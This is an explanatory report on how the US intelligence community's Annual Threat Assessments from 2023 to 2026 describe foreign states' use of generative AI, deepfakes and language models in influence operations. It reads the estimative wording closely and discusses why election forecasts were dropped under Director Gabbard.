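# What the US Annual Threat Assessments of 2023 to 2025 said about AI in foreign influence operations

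## What is the Annual Threat Assessment, and how should its wording be read?

The Annual Threat Assessment is an unclassified report in which the US intelligence agencies, officially known together as the Intelligence Community, describe the main threats to the country for Congress and the public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, publishes it on their behalf. An edition runs to roughly thirty or forty pages and covers subjects from nuclear arsenals to fentanyl, with only a handful of sentences on foreign states' use of AI to sway opinion and elections. A comparison between years can therefore depend on one word, such as "may" or "probably", and on the date when the drafters stopped taking in new information.

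### The legal duty and the dates

Congress made the report a legal requirement in December 2020, through Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, now in the U.S. Code as "Annual reports on worldwide threats". The Director of National Intelligence must coordinate the report with the heads of the intelligence agencies and send it to the intelligence and armed services committees of both chambers by the first Monday in February each year. The report must be unclassified, though the Director may add a classified annex if needed to protect intelligence sources and methods. If the committees ask, the Director must also testify about the report in open session, and may discuss classified matters in a closed hearing immediately afterwards.

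The covers of the 2023 and 2024 editions of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* give a full date, while the 2025 cover gives only the month. ODNI released the first two to the public on 8 March 2023 and 11 March 2024, according to its news releases (ODNI, 2023; ODNI, 2024). The trade outlet HSToday reported that the 2025 edition was released on 25 March (*ODNI's 2025 Annual Threat Assessment Warns of Intensifying Global Challenges from China*, 2025). Tulsi Gabbard, the new Director, presented it to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that day.

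| Edition | Date on the cover | Information cut-off | Public release | Cut-off to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 February 2023 | 18 January 2023 | 8 March 2023 | 7 weeks |
| 2024 | 5 February 2024 | 22 January 2024 | 11 March 2024 | 7 weeks |
| 2025 | March 2025 | 18 March 2025 | 25 March 2025 | 1 week |

The 2023 and 2024 editions are both dated the first Monday in February, which was the deadline. The 2025 edition missed that deadline, as its information cut-off came six weeks later. An edition's cut-off matters more than its cover date. Work on the 2024 edition stopped more than nine months before the presidential election of November 2024, so anything in it about that election is a forecast. The 2025 edition could draw on the whole campaign.

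### Who writes it, and what stays outside it

The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts inside ODNI, prepares the text with analysts from the agencies. For the 2025 edition, ODNI wrote that the Council had also worked with the wider government and with foreign and outside experts.

None of the three forewords explains how the agencies settle the wording. The nearest public account is in the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an estimate of that country's nuclear program, which describes how a more formal product, the National Intelligence Estimate, is written. One or more analysts write a draft and the Council criticizes it. Agency representatives then go through the full text line by line and decide how much confidence each judgment deserves, and a board of agency heads reviews the result. If the Annual Threat Assessment goes through a similar process, every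 agency has accepted its wording. That probably favors cautious stock phrases. It also makes a changed verb more likely to be deliberate than it would be in one person's essay.

Drafters can record a separate view by naming who holds it, and a sentence that names no one gives the agencies' common view. In 2025, for example, ODNI attributed to the CIA the assessment that a research-related origin of Covid-19 was more likely than a natural one. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) reports the agencies' judgment that China had considered trying to change the outcome of the presidential race but had not gone ahead. It attributes a different view to the National Intelligence Officer for Cyber, the Council's senior analyst on that subject, who thought China had taken some steps against Donald Trump's reelection.

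The Director's testimony is a separate, shorter text that differs from the written report. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*, Gabbard (2025) offered the "collective assessment" of 18 intelligence organizations. She gave more than 54,000 deaths from synthetic opioids in the twelve months to October 2024, while the report gives more than 52,000. Her prepared statement also omits foreign states' influence operations, which the report covers in one section for China and another for Russia. An omission at a hearing is therefore weak evidence of what the agencies concluded, and the written reports are better for comparing across years.

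The agencies keep some of what they know secret, and in all three forewords the National Intelligence Council offers to give policymakers more information in a classified setting. In its report on the 2020 election, the Council stated that the public and classified versions contained identical judgments, and that the public version lacked only the full supporting information and the discussion of sources. The forewords of the Annual Threat Assessments give no such assurance. When a sentence disappears from one year to the next, the agencies may have changed their minds, cut it for space, or kept it for the classified setting. Readers cannot tell which from the public text alone, nor can they tell why the 2026 edition does not mention foreign threats to US elections.

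### Words of likelihood

US intelligence analysts must express probability using a fixed set of terms, known as estimative language. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), lists the terms and applies to all US intelligence agencies.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
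| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable, probably | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain(ly) | nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Probably" is weaker here than it may sound, because it covers likelihoods from slightly above 50 percent to 80 percent.

The likelihood of an event is also different from an analyst's confidence in the judgment, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it. An analyst can therefore have high confidence that something is unlikely. The 2007 Iran estimate still combined the two, as in "with moderate confidence that Iran probably would use covert facilities". ODNI now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence.

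The word "may" is not on the list. The clearest official explanation of it comes from the National Intelligence Council, which wrote in 2007, before the current directive, that "might" or "may" can mean that analysts are "unable to assess the likelihood", generally because information is missing, sketchy or fragmented. A "may" sentence therefore has no percentage band, and the true odds could be 5 percent or 70 percent.

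Readers still tend to attach odds to words such as "probably" and "may". Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a CIA survey declassified in the 1990s, reports the odds that 240 analysts and 63 policy officers attached to such words. Wark counted a consensus where at least 70 percent of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Probably" easily met that test. The most common answer among analysts was 75 percent, and nine in ten were within ten points of it. "May" barely met it, with 73 percent of analysts within ten points of the most common answer, 50 percent. The most common answer for "might", "could" and "possibly" was also 50 percent, but the answers varied too much to count as a consensus. The survey was informal and is decades old, so the general pattern matters more than the exact figures. Someone who reads "may" in the assessment is apt to take it as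 "about even", although the assessment gives no such figure.

### "May use", "probably plans to use" and "is using"

These phrases can look like steps on one ladder, but they make different kinds of claim.

In the 2025 edition, ODNI wrote that Russia "is using AI to create highly-capable deepfakes to spread misinformation". This describes present conduct, without a qualifier such as "probably". One well-documented case would largely support the claim, but the sentence does not cover how often Russia does this or how well it works. The claim is still a judgment, and the National Intelligence Council cautioned in 2007 that its assessments were not facts or proof.

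The same edition says that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), "probably plans to use large language models" (AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and can write it) to produce deceptive information and fake news and to imitate personas. "Probably" means a 55 to 80 percent chance, but that range applies only to whether the PLA has such a plan, not to whether it will carry it out, so finding no such operation a year later would not refute the statement. As a hypothetical example, if analysts put the chance of a plan at 70 percent and thought half of such plans are carried out, the chance of actual use through such a plan would be 35 percent.

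The word "may" commits the agencies to the least. In the 2025 passage on Chinese missiles, the army "probably is fielding" one new ballistic missile, and a few paragraphs later China "may be exploring development" of intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. The drafters could have used "probably" for the second program too, but did not. Similarly, a sentence that a state "may use" AI against an election means only that the agencies think this is possible and worth mentioning. The sentence would not be wrong if no such operation took place.

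That is not necessarily evasion. Sherman Kent, an early leader of CIA analysis, pointed out in *Words of Estimative Probability* that some estimates concern things "no man alive can know", because the foreign leaders may not yet have decided. Analysts can in principle find out whether a government is using AI in propaganda today, but they may not be able to know whether it will do so against an election next year.

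A shift from "may" to "is using" between editions therefore changes the subject from a possibility to current behavior, and also makes the tone firmer. Under Directive 203, analysts should tell readers when a major judgment has changed, and the 2007 Iran estimate included a side-by-side table of old and new judgments. The contents pages of the three Annual Threat Assessments list neither such a table nor a key to the likelihood terms, so readers have to compare the sentences themselves.

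### Terms for the operations and the technology

Malign influence has more than one official definition. ODNI's web page *Foreign Malign Influence Center* defines it as subversive, undeclared, coercive or criminal activity by foreign governments, non-state actors or their proxies to affect another nation's attitudes or behavior. The statutory definition is narrower. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024), it covers a "hostile effort" by or for the government of Russia, Iran, North Korea, China or another country designated by the Center's director to influence US opinion or policy, including elections. The core idea is a covert, deceptive or coercive effort by a foreign state to shape another country's opinion, politics or policy.

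The agencies distinguish election influence from election interference. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council defined election influence as overt and covert efforts by foreign governments, or people acting for them, to affect an election, whether through candidates, parties, voters or political processes. Election interference is the subset of influence aimed at the technical work of registering voters, casting and counting ballots, or reporting results. A cloned voice of a candidate would normally count as influence, and tampering with a registration database as interference. Everyday usage blurs the two, so readers can mistake "no interference" for "no influence". In the 2021 report, the agencies had no indications that any foreign actor had tried to alter the voting process in 2020, but they assessed that Vladimir Putin had authorized influence operations against the same election.

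Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that passes for a record of something real. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, another ODNI office, has described deepfakes as "false but convincing image, video, and audio" and expressed concern about their use in influence campaigns. A fabricated article is text and so not a deepfake, which makes a claim about deepfakes narrower than one about generative AI.

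Congress created the Foreign Malign Influence Center in December 2019, after the agencies reported on Russia's efforts to influence the 2016 presidential election. The Congressional Research Service also cites growing concern about disinformation campaigns that use tools such as AI. The Center began work inside ODNI on 23 September 2022. Its job was to bring together all the agencies' intelligence on foreign malign influence and to warn Congress and policymakers. It also led the process for telling the public about operations against US elections, in which a panel of agency representatives weighed the evidence and senior officials decided whether and when to speak. The National Intelligence Council prepares the Annual Threat Assessment, but the Center was the government's main office for assembling evidence on foreign propaganda until Gabbard moved to dismantle it in 2025.

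### What the format leaves out

The judgments are short and give little indication of their sources. Under Directive 203, analysts should describe the sources behind their judgments in a way that suits each product's purpose. In a public survey of worldwide threats, that can mean not describing them at all. The sentence on Chinese plans for language models includes no date, military unit or document, so an outsider can test it only against evidence from elsewhere.

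The report's coverage is selective. In both 2023 and 2024, ODNI described it as "not an exhaustive assessment of all global challenges". The 2023 edition focuses on the coming year, and the 2024 and 2025 editions focus "primarily" on it, so they might omit a use of AI that the agencies expected in three or four years. The 2023 and 2024 introductions also state that the order of topics does not necessarily reflect their importance, a notice that is absent from the 2025 introduction.

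The agencies also do not judge whether an operation changed votes. The National Intelligence Council explained in 2021 that the agencies assess the intentions, capabilities and actions of foreign actors, and do not analyze US political processes or public opinion. Finding out whether a fake video persuaded anyone would require studying American voters. A sentence about Russian deepfakes therefore covers Russia's conduct but not its effect on Americans.

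## What did the 2023 and 2024 editions say about AI in influence operations?

The agencies had warned about deepfakes four years before the 2023 edition. In January 2019 the US Intelligence Community (2019) presented its *Worldwide Threat Assessment*, a forerunner of today's report, to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The assessment said that foreign adversaries "probably will attempt to use deep fakes or similar machine-learning technologies" to make convincing false images, audio and video for influence campaigns against the United States and its allies. The warning is in the section on online influence and elections, which begins by judging that adversaries probably already saw the 2020 elections as an opportunity.

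The word "probably" made that forecast fairly firm, but it had no end date and named no country, so a deepfake from almost any hostile state in almost any later year would have confirmed it. The same section has separate items on Russia, China and Iran, none of which mentions AI.

The public hearings that went with these assessments, which used to be annual, then lapsed until April 2021, according to the University of Southern California's election security website (USC, 2021). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2021), which came out with the April hearings, does not warn about deepfakes. It mentions AI only in a section on emerging technology, as one of the fields China considered critical to its future and as a focus of Russian military research.

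The 2021 edition reported that Iran sent threatening messages to American voters around the 2020 election, and that Iranian hackers later spread information about US election officials. Neither required AI. The edition did not explain why the deepfake warning had been dropped. Perhaps the agencies had seen no deepfakes worth reporting in 2020, or perhaps they needed the space, since the 2021 edition has 27 pages, while the contents list for 2019 runs to page 40.

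### The 2023 edition: data and automation

The 2023 edition mentions AI by name only twice and never uses the terms "generative AI" or "deepfake". Its information cut-off came seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. One of the two sentences that mention AI concerns China, and the other is a general remark that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, are spreading faster than companies and governments can shape norms for them.

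The sentence on AI is the last item in the section on China's malign influence operations. ODNI wrote that China was rapidly improving its AI and "big data analytics" (the automated analysis of very large collections of data), and that these capabilities "could expand beyond domestic use". The sentence gives no example of such use, but elsewhere in the edition ODNI described how China uses data at home, mostly to watch people. It wrote that China leads the world in surveillance and censorship, and collects genetic and health data from its whole population, which helps it monitor and control society. The AI sentence also comes directly after a passage on China's monitoring of its students abroad and its pressure on critics, so it was probably about finding and tracking people rather than writing propaganda.

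The 2024 edition supports that reading. ODNI repeated the sentence almost word for word but moved it from the influence section to the section on China's intelligence operations. It also removed the hedge about expanding beyond domestic use, and the sentence now ended with "for intelligence operations".

Two other passages in the 2023 edition relate to AI without naming it. In the technology section, ODNI wrote that the analysis of massive amounts of data had the potential to "shape political discourse through disinformation operations". It added that adversaries were acquiring many kinds of data, including personal information on US citizens, that could make their influence operations more effective. The concern is presumably targeting, since someone who knows a great deal about an audience can choose whom to reach and with what message. This use of AI is harder for outsiders to notice than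 a fabricated video, because the message itself may look ordinary.

The second passage forecasts that malicious use of digital technology by foreign states in general would become "more pervasive, automated, targeted, and complex" over the next few years and would further threaten to distort public information. "Automated" could include language models, but it could equally mean bots, the simple programs that had been reposting messages on social media for years. The only automated techniques the assessment goes on to name are for surveillance and for "identity resolution", which means matching scattered records to one person.

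The Russia chapter does not mention AI. ODNI described an operation that relied on intelligence services, state media, contacts in American politics and journalism, and a large network of websites that posed as independent news sources. The Iran chapter has a heading called "Cyber and Malign Influence Operations", but the single paragraph under it covers only cyber attacks.

The early cut-off explains only part of this. Seven weeks is very little time for many agencies to study a new product and agree on what to say about it, so the absence of ChatGPT-style text generation is unsurprising. But the cut-off doesn't explain the absence of deepfakes, which the agencies had warned about in 2019 and which had improved since then.

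### The 2024 edition: generative AI by name

By the 2024 edition's information cut-off, 22 January 2024, ChatGPT had been public for almost fourteen months. The term "generative AI" appears five times in that edition. Two uses concern science and industry, such as drug discovery, and the other three concern China's influence operations, Russia's influence operations, and the repression of critics abroad.

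ODNI wrote much of the new language in the 2024 edition by editing sentences from the 2023 edition.

| Subject of the sentence | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| How Russia's influence actors have adapted | They hide their hand by passing messages through proxy websites, people and organizations | They hide their hand better and "may use new technologies, such as generative AI" |
| New technologies that governments are likely to use for repression | "particularly automated surveillance and identity resolution techniques" | "including generative AI" |
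| What the contest between democratic and authoritarian governments exploits | "global information flows" | "technological advancements", among them AI, biotechnology and microelectronics |

These edits look more like updates to a standing text, with generative AI as the latest example, than reports of newly discovered operations. But the claims that China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence work and that Russia was making deepfakes have no counterpart in the 2023 edition.

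### China's experiments, and an easy misreading

In the section on China's malign influence, ODNI wrote that the country was showing more sophistication, "including experimenting with generative AI". ODNI did not qualify this with "may" or "probably", so it presented the experiments as already under way. The claim is still modest, because an experiment could be a few test images that were never released or a set of published posts. ODNI did not specify the language, platform, audience or results.

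In the next sentence of the same paragraph, ODNI made a separate point, that TikTok accounts belonging to a Chinese propaganda arm "reportedly targeted candidates from both political parties" during the 2022 midterm campaign. A hurried reader can easily misread the two sentences together as saying that China used AI on TikTok against American candidates.

The text does not support that story. Both sentences illustrate China's growing sophistication, but only one involves AI. The AI experiments are described in the present tense, while the TikTok activity dates from 2022. The agencies also stated the AI experiments directly but used "reportedly" for the TikTok accounts, which signals that they were relaying someone else's report.

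The timing is another reason for caution about linking the TikTok accounts to AI. The midterm vote was on 8 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT was released. AI image generators were already publicly available, so the accounts could have used some AI, but the 2024 edition gives no evidence that they did. An accurate summary would say separately that China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence operations and that Chinese TikTok accounts had reportedly targeted candidates in 2022.

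### Russia: "may use" and "is using"

The 2024 edition has two statements about Russia and AI-made content, fourteen pages apart, and they do not fit together well.

In the Russia chapter, ODNI wrote that Russian influence actors "may use" generative AI to improve their capabilities and their "reach into Western audiences". In the technology section, it wrote that Russia "is using AI to create deepfakes" and was developing the ability to fool experts. Making deepfakes with AI is a use of generative AI, so the Russia chapter, taken literally, presents as a possibility something that the technology section reports as a fact.

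The two passages are easiest to reconcile if they concern different audiences. The "may" sentence is about reaching people in the West, while the deepfake passage adds that people in "warzones and unstable political environments" may be among the most valuable targets. Ukraine fits that description, although the passage does not name it. On this reading, Russia was already making deepfakes, but it was unclear whether its propagandists would use such tools in campaigns against Western countries.

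A government can also make deepfakes for practice, or to test whether specialists can detect them, before it uses any in an operation. The remark about fooling experts suggests that Russia was still trying to improve the quality of its deepfakes, and that experts could still spot at least some of them.

This reconciliation is plausible but not certain. The deepfake claim has no geographic limit, the sentence about war zones also contains a "may", and neither passage refers to the other. A more mundane explanation is that, with so many contributors to the report, different specialists drafted the two passages from different reporting and nobody made them consistent.

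The Russia chapter, quoted alone, gives the impression that Russian use of generative AI was hypothetical in early 2024. Quoting only the technology section could suggest that Russia was already aiming deepfakes at American voters, which the agencies did not claim.

In the technology section, ODNI also listed "rampant deepfakes and misinformation" among the unintended consequences of rapid progress in AI, along with AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. There, ODNI presented deepfakes as a side effect of a technology that is spreading everywhere and did not attribute them to any state.

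### AI and the 2024 election

In the 2024 edition, published in a presidential election year, ODNI considered whether each of three countries would try to influence the vote. It discussed their use of AI separately.

| Country | Attempt to influence the 2024 elections | AI in influence operations |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | "probably will attempt" | "may use" generative AI toward Western audiences; "is using AI to create deepfakes" |
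| China | "may attempt" | "experimenting with generative AI" |
| Iran | "may attempt" | nothing |

No sentence in the edition links AI to a US election. The agencies judged that Russia would probably try to affect the vote, but they gave no probability for its use of AI to reach Western audiences. It would therefore be a mistake to report that Russia would probably use AI against the election.

ODNI expected that any Chinese attempt to influence the election would aim to sideline critics of China and magnify divisions in American society. It said Chinese actors had become more capable of covert influence and disinformation, but did not link this to AI. It also said that people Beijing did not directly supervise might act on their own, in ways they believed the government would welcome. In that case, Chinese operations could have taken place, with or without AI, even if Beijing had decided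 to stay out of the election.

The 2024 edition did not warn that Iran might use AI in that year's US election, though Iran may well have been interested in AI. ODNI recalled that in 2020 Iranian hackers had obtained or tried to obtain voter information, sent threatening emails to voters and spread disinformation about the election. It added that the same people had since developed "a new set of techniques" that Iran could deploy in 2024. Readers might assume that these techniques involved AI because it was so widely discussed that year, but ODNI described them as a combination of cyber and influence capabilities. That suggests hacking in support of propaganda, much as in 2020.

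### Generative AI against critics abroad

The remaining passage is about transnational repression, the agencies' term for a government's efforts to silence its critics and emigrant communities in other countries. ODNI listed physical methods including assassination, abduction, the abuse of arrest warrants and the intimidation of relatives. It forecast that in the years ahead governments "are likely to exploit new and more intrusive technologies" to do the same, and gave generative AI as an example.

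This belongs with influence operations because malign influence includes coercion as well as deception. When a government frightens its exiles into silence, it changes what people in their new country hear about that government. ODNI wrote that the targets include people in the United States.

This forecast is the only 2024 statement about AI in influence or repression that uses a term from the agencies' likelihood scale. The term makes it nominally stronger than the forecast about Russian propaganda in the West, but "likely" applies to new and intrusive technologies as a group, and generative AI is only one example. The forecast would still be largely right if governments bought better spyware and never used generative AI.

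The assessment did not explain how generative AI would help. The only technology it described in any detail was commercial spyware, for which at least 74 countries signed contracts with private companies between 2011 and 2023. It also mentioned a deceptive tactic used against Chinese expatriates, who were falsely accused of making bomb threats and in some cases faced police investigations, canceled visas or detention. Generative AI could make this kind of deception easier, for example by imitating a person's writing or voice, but ODNI did not make this connection.

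## What changed in the 2025 edition under Tulsi Gabbard, and why?

The 2025 edition has firmer language about AI in influence operations than the 2024 edition, and less material on foreign threats to US elections. It was the first edition under a new Director, had a new layout, and followed an election campaign that the agencies had watched from start to finish. Any of these could explain some of the changes.

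### China: from experiments to a dated example

In 2024, ODNI described China as "experimenting with generative AI". The 2025 edition omits that phrase and makes three new statements in two parts of the China chapter.

The first, in the technology section, is the judgment that the Chinese army "probably plans" to use large language models for deception, fake news and false personas, and to "enable attack networks". ODNI did not explain the last purpose, which may refer to hacking rather than persuasion. ODNI also did not name a target, so the army might want these tools for a war over Taiwan, peacetime propaganda abroad, or both.

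The other two statements are in the section on malign influence. ODNI judged that Beijing "is likely to feel emboldened" and to turn to malign influence more often over the next few years, especially as it "fields AI" to make its operations better and harder to detect. The word "likely" applies to Beijing's confidence. The clause about AI has no likelihood term, so the agencies seem to have assumed that China would put AI into service, which goes further than experimenting with it. Avoiding detection is also a new purpose. ODNI did not say how China would use AI for this, but language models could vary the wording of posts, since identical posts can expose a network of fake accounts.

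The third statement is an example. ODNI wrote that in 2024 "pro-China online actors" tried to sow divisions over subjects such as drug use, immigration and abortion, using AI-generated news anchors and fake accounts with AI-generated profile pictures. This is the only AI operation in the three editions for which ODNI gives a year, a technique and a subject.

"Pro-China" describes a point of view, and the people behind the accounts could have been officials, contractors or volunteers. ODNI gave the case as an example of the growing capabilities of "PRC actors" (from the People's Republic of China), which suggests that the agencies saw some connection to the country, but it did not write that the Chinese government ran the accounts.

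The sentence that introduces this example comes almost word for word from the 2024 edition's passage on US elections. There it appeared between a forecast that China "may attempt" to influence the 2024 vote and a warning that people outside Beijing's direct supervision might act on their own. The 2025 edition keeps the sentence, drops the forecast and the warning, and adds the AI example. It contains no new forecast about China and US elections. It also drops "undermine democracy" from the list of China's aims, but adds that Beijing wants to weaken the United States "internally and globally".

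### Russia and Iran: AI and elections in separate places

ODNI said in 2024 that Russia was making deepfakes and still developing the ability to fool experts. In 2025 it dropped its earlier remark about audiences in war zones, called the deepfakes "highly-capable" and gave their purposes as spreading misinformation, conducting malign influence operations and stoking fear. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) is therefore mistaken that the 2025 edition did not describe the intent behind Russian deepfakes, though it is right that the edition left out their consequences.

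The deepfake sentence is in the technology section of the Russia chapter, next to a sentence about anti-drone equipment. The same section opens by describing Russia's uses of AI as "nascent". The two descriptions are compatible, since a young program can produce a few very good fakes, but each gives a different impression when quoted alone.

The 2025 edition discusses elections in its section on Russian malign influence, which does not mention AI. ODNI judged that Moscow "probably believes" its efforts to influence US elections are worthwhile whether or not they affect the outcome, because creating doubt about the electoral system is one of its main objectives. ODNI named the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog, both under US sanctions, and the state media outlet RT as the organizations involved. It expected that Russian influence activities would "almost certainly" grow in sophistication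 and volume. The 2025 edition drops the 2024 sentence that Russia "may use" generative AI to reach Western audiences, and contains nothing specific about Russian AI aimed at the West.

The 2025 edition's most detailed account of an operation against a US campaign concerns Iran. In June 2024 someone working for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, broke into the email account of a person with informal ties to Donald Trump's campaign and used it to send a deceptive email to people inside the campaign. The Guard Corps later tried to manipulate American journalists into leaking stolen material. ODNI did not mention AI anywhere in the Iran chapter.

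The table sets out the statements about AI in influence operations, along with two on intelligence work and repression that bear on them.

| Country | Edition | Claim | Verb | Place in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2023 | AI and big data analytics may spread beyond domestic use | "could expand" | China: malign influence |
| China | 2024 | Generative AI in influence activity | "experimenting with" | China: malign influence |
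| China | 2024 | Better AI and data analytics for intelligence operations | "is rapidly expanding and improving" | China: intelligence operations |
| China | 2025 | Language models for deception, fake news and false personas | "probably plans to use" | China: technology |
| China | 2025 | AI to improve influence work and avoid detection | "fields" | China: malign influence |
| China | 2025 | AI news anchors and profile pictures, by "pro-China online actors" | "used" | China: malign influence |
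| Russia | 2023 | None | – | – |
| Russia | 2024 | Generative AI to reach Western audiences | "may use" | Russia: malign influence |
| Russia | 2024 | Deepfakes | "is using" | Disruptive technology |
| Russia | 2025 | "Highly-capable" deepfakes | "is using" | Russia: technology |
| Iran | All three | None | – | – |
| No single country | 2024 | Generative AI to repress critics abroad | "are likely to exploit" | Digital authoritarianism |

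### Does any sentence link AI to a US election?

No sentence in the 2025 edition links AI to elections. Only three sentences contain the word "election" or "elections", and none of them mentions AI. One is about a man arrested for planning an election-day attack in the name of the Islamic State, one is about Russia's view of US elections, and one is about the choice of a president in Lebanon. The passage on the Iranian break-in doesn't mention AI either.

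The Chinese news anchors come closest. The posts date from 2024, when immigration and abortion were major campaign issues, so it is reasonable to suspect an electoral purpose. But ODNI said only that the purpose was to sow divisions, and did not specify that the audience was American. The agencies also did not say that Russia aimed deepfakes at the election, though a reader could infer this from the two Russian passages together, and it may be true.

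The 2024 edition had no such sentence either, so this is not a change, but officials had made the connection elsewhere. Avril Haines, Gabbard's predecessor, told senators in 2024 that generative AI and big data analytics were "increasing the threat" to that year's elections (*DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*). She said these technologies let more actors run targeted campaigns, made sophisticated content cheaper, made operations harder to trace, and helped foreign actors adapt messages to different languages and cultures more efficiently. As an example of AI in a foreign election, she cited a fake audio recording that appeared two days before Slovakia's parliamentary vote in September 2023.

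At the hearing on the 2024 edition, Brett Holmgren, then the State Department's intelligence chief, said generative AI would "lower the barrier" for actors with few resources to interfere in elections, according to Defense One. Haines said Russia was using AI tools in its influence efforts in Ukraine, which fits the idea that the 2024 deepfake passage was mainly about that war. Since officials said these things in public but left them out of the written assessment, the absence of a sentence about AI and US elections in the 2025 edition is weak evidence that the agencies saw no connection.

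### Criminals first, then countries

The 2023 and 2024 editions open their main text with China. The 2025 edition opens with four pages on drug traffickers, Islamist terrorists and other criminals, then covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and ends with how those four states cooperate. In the foreword, ODNI described this arrangement as "by actor or perpetrator".

The new arrangement left out two cross-country sections from 2024, one on disruptive technology and the other on digital authoritarianism and transnational repression. This removed the AI statements that named no country, including the forecast that governments would probably use intrusive new technologies, such as generative AI, against critics abroad. The 2025 edition also omitted the warning about "rampant deepfakes". It kept the claim about Russian deepfakes because that could be moved to the Russia chapter.

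The 2025 edition puts cartels first and omits the earlier editions' caution that the order of topics is not a ranking. Readers may naturally assume that the agencies considered cartels the greatest threat, but the text includes no statement either way.

### What is known about the drafting

Gabbard took office on 12 February 2025, less than five weeks before the information cut-off. The report was already past its legal deadline of 3 February, so analysts had probably drafted much of the text before she arrived. There was still time to rearrange it and cut sections, but no public record shows which passages changed in those weeks or who chose the new order.

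The Senate hearing on 25 March did little to explain the changes. Senators spent much of it on a leaked group chat in which senior officials discussed military strikes in Yemen. The most useful exchange about the drafting concerned climate change, which had its own section in 2023 but was missing in 2025. Senator Angus King asked Gabbard whether she had ordered the omission. She said she did not recall doing so, and that the assessment focused on the most direct threats to national security. It therefore remains unclear whether the Director's office or the analysts dropped the subject, and the same uncertainty applies to the sections on technology and digital repression.

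### Weighing the explanations

The election calendar gave the agencies a good reason to drop the sentences on what China and Iran "may attempt", but it didn't require them to. The 2025 edition deals primarily with the coming year, when no regular federal election was due, and the forecasts about the 2024 vote had expired. But the agencies' January 2019 assessment, also written in a year without a regular federal election, looked ahead to the 2020 vote, and the 2025 edition itself still discusses Russia's interest in US elections.

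New evidence from the 2024 campaign best explains the sharper wording, such as the dated Chinese example and the account of an Iranian break-in where there had been only a forecast. It may also explain why the 2025 edition described Russia's deepfakes as "highly-capable", though ODNI cited no case. It does not explain why the warning about China and US elections disappeared. If anything, AI-made posts on divisive issues during a campaign were a reason to renew that warning.

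The 2025 edition's new layout, organized by actor, explains nearly all the cuts to statements that named no country. It doesn't explain why the edition dropped the forecast about China and US elections, because the section on China's malign influence is still there.

The 2025 edition begins with drugs, terrorism and migration, probably because they were priorities for the new administration. There is less reason to think that anyone softened the material on AI or foreign influence. The claims about AI became firmer under Gabbard, and someone who wanted to play down Russian election influence would probably have cut the sentence on why Moscow finds it worthwhile. Politics might explain why the one operation against a campaign that ODNI described in detail was against Trump's, but that case was also well documented and had a clear culprit.

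These explanations overlap, since a political decision about priorities could have produced the new layout. New evidence seems the most likely cause of the wording on AI. The case for a political cause is stronger for what happened next.

### The cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center

In August 2025 Gabbard announced a plan to cut ODNI's staff by more than 40 percent. The plan included dismantling the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moving its core work to other parts of the office. She argued that the Center duplicated work done elsewhere and that the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing speech.

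The announcement came five months after the 2025 edition, so it cannot explain the changes in that edition, though it could have affected the next one. The National Intelligence Council could still draw on the individual agencies, but it no longer had a separate office to combine their evidence on foreign influence. Other American work on misinformation was also shrinking. Defense One reported in March 2026 that over two years the administration and the Republican Party had shut a State Department office, made universities stop their monitoring programs and pressed social media companies to end moderation.

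### The 2026 edition

ODNI released the 2026 edition on 18 March 2026, less than eight months before the midterm elections of 3 November. Its information cut-off was four days before release. If the 2025 edition had omitted election forecasts mainly because of the election calendar, the 2026 edition should have included them.

The only election ODNI mentioned was one planned in Haiti. Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026) reported that this was the first time in nearly a decade that the annual assessment had left out foreign threats to US elections.

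The 2026 edition gives AI more prominence than earlier editions, with a section near the front. In that section, ODNI notes that generative AI can produce "realistic video and audio", but does not connect this with propaganda. It discusses AI in military targeting, weapons design, cyber operations and intelligence analysis, and the need for humans to stay in control.

The 2026 text still mentions foreign influence. ODNI lists "disinformation and influence operations" among Russia's tools for competing below the level of open war, and notes that Russia often hides its role. It also describes campaigns by Russian-backed organizations in the Western Balkans. The China chapter no longer has a section on malign influence, so it does not follow up on the 2025 forecast that Beijing would grow bolder as it fielded AI. The text uses "information operations" to describe terrorist groups' spreading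 of propaganda to inspire attacks.

The political influence on the structure is better documented this time. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told senators that the assessment followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy, beginning with threats to the homeland. That explains the order of the chapters, but not why foreign efforts to influence American voters would fall outside threats to the homeland. Her only example of AI misuse by hackers was an extortion operation in August 2025 against governments, health services and religious institutions.

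At the hearing, Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Gabbard whether she was saying that the midterms faced no foreign threat. She neither confirmed nor denied a threat, replying that the agencies remained focused on "any collection and intelligence that show a potential foreign threat", as Defense One reported.

One innocent explanation is that the agencies had found no specific plot by March. But the 2024 edition based its forecasts about China and Russia on their motives, past conduct and growing capabilities, and analysts could have written similar sentences in 2026. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, may have crowded out other subjects, but a warning like the 2024 edition's takes only a sentence or two.

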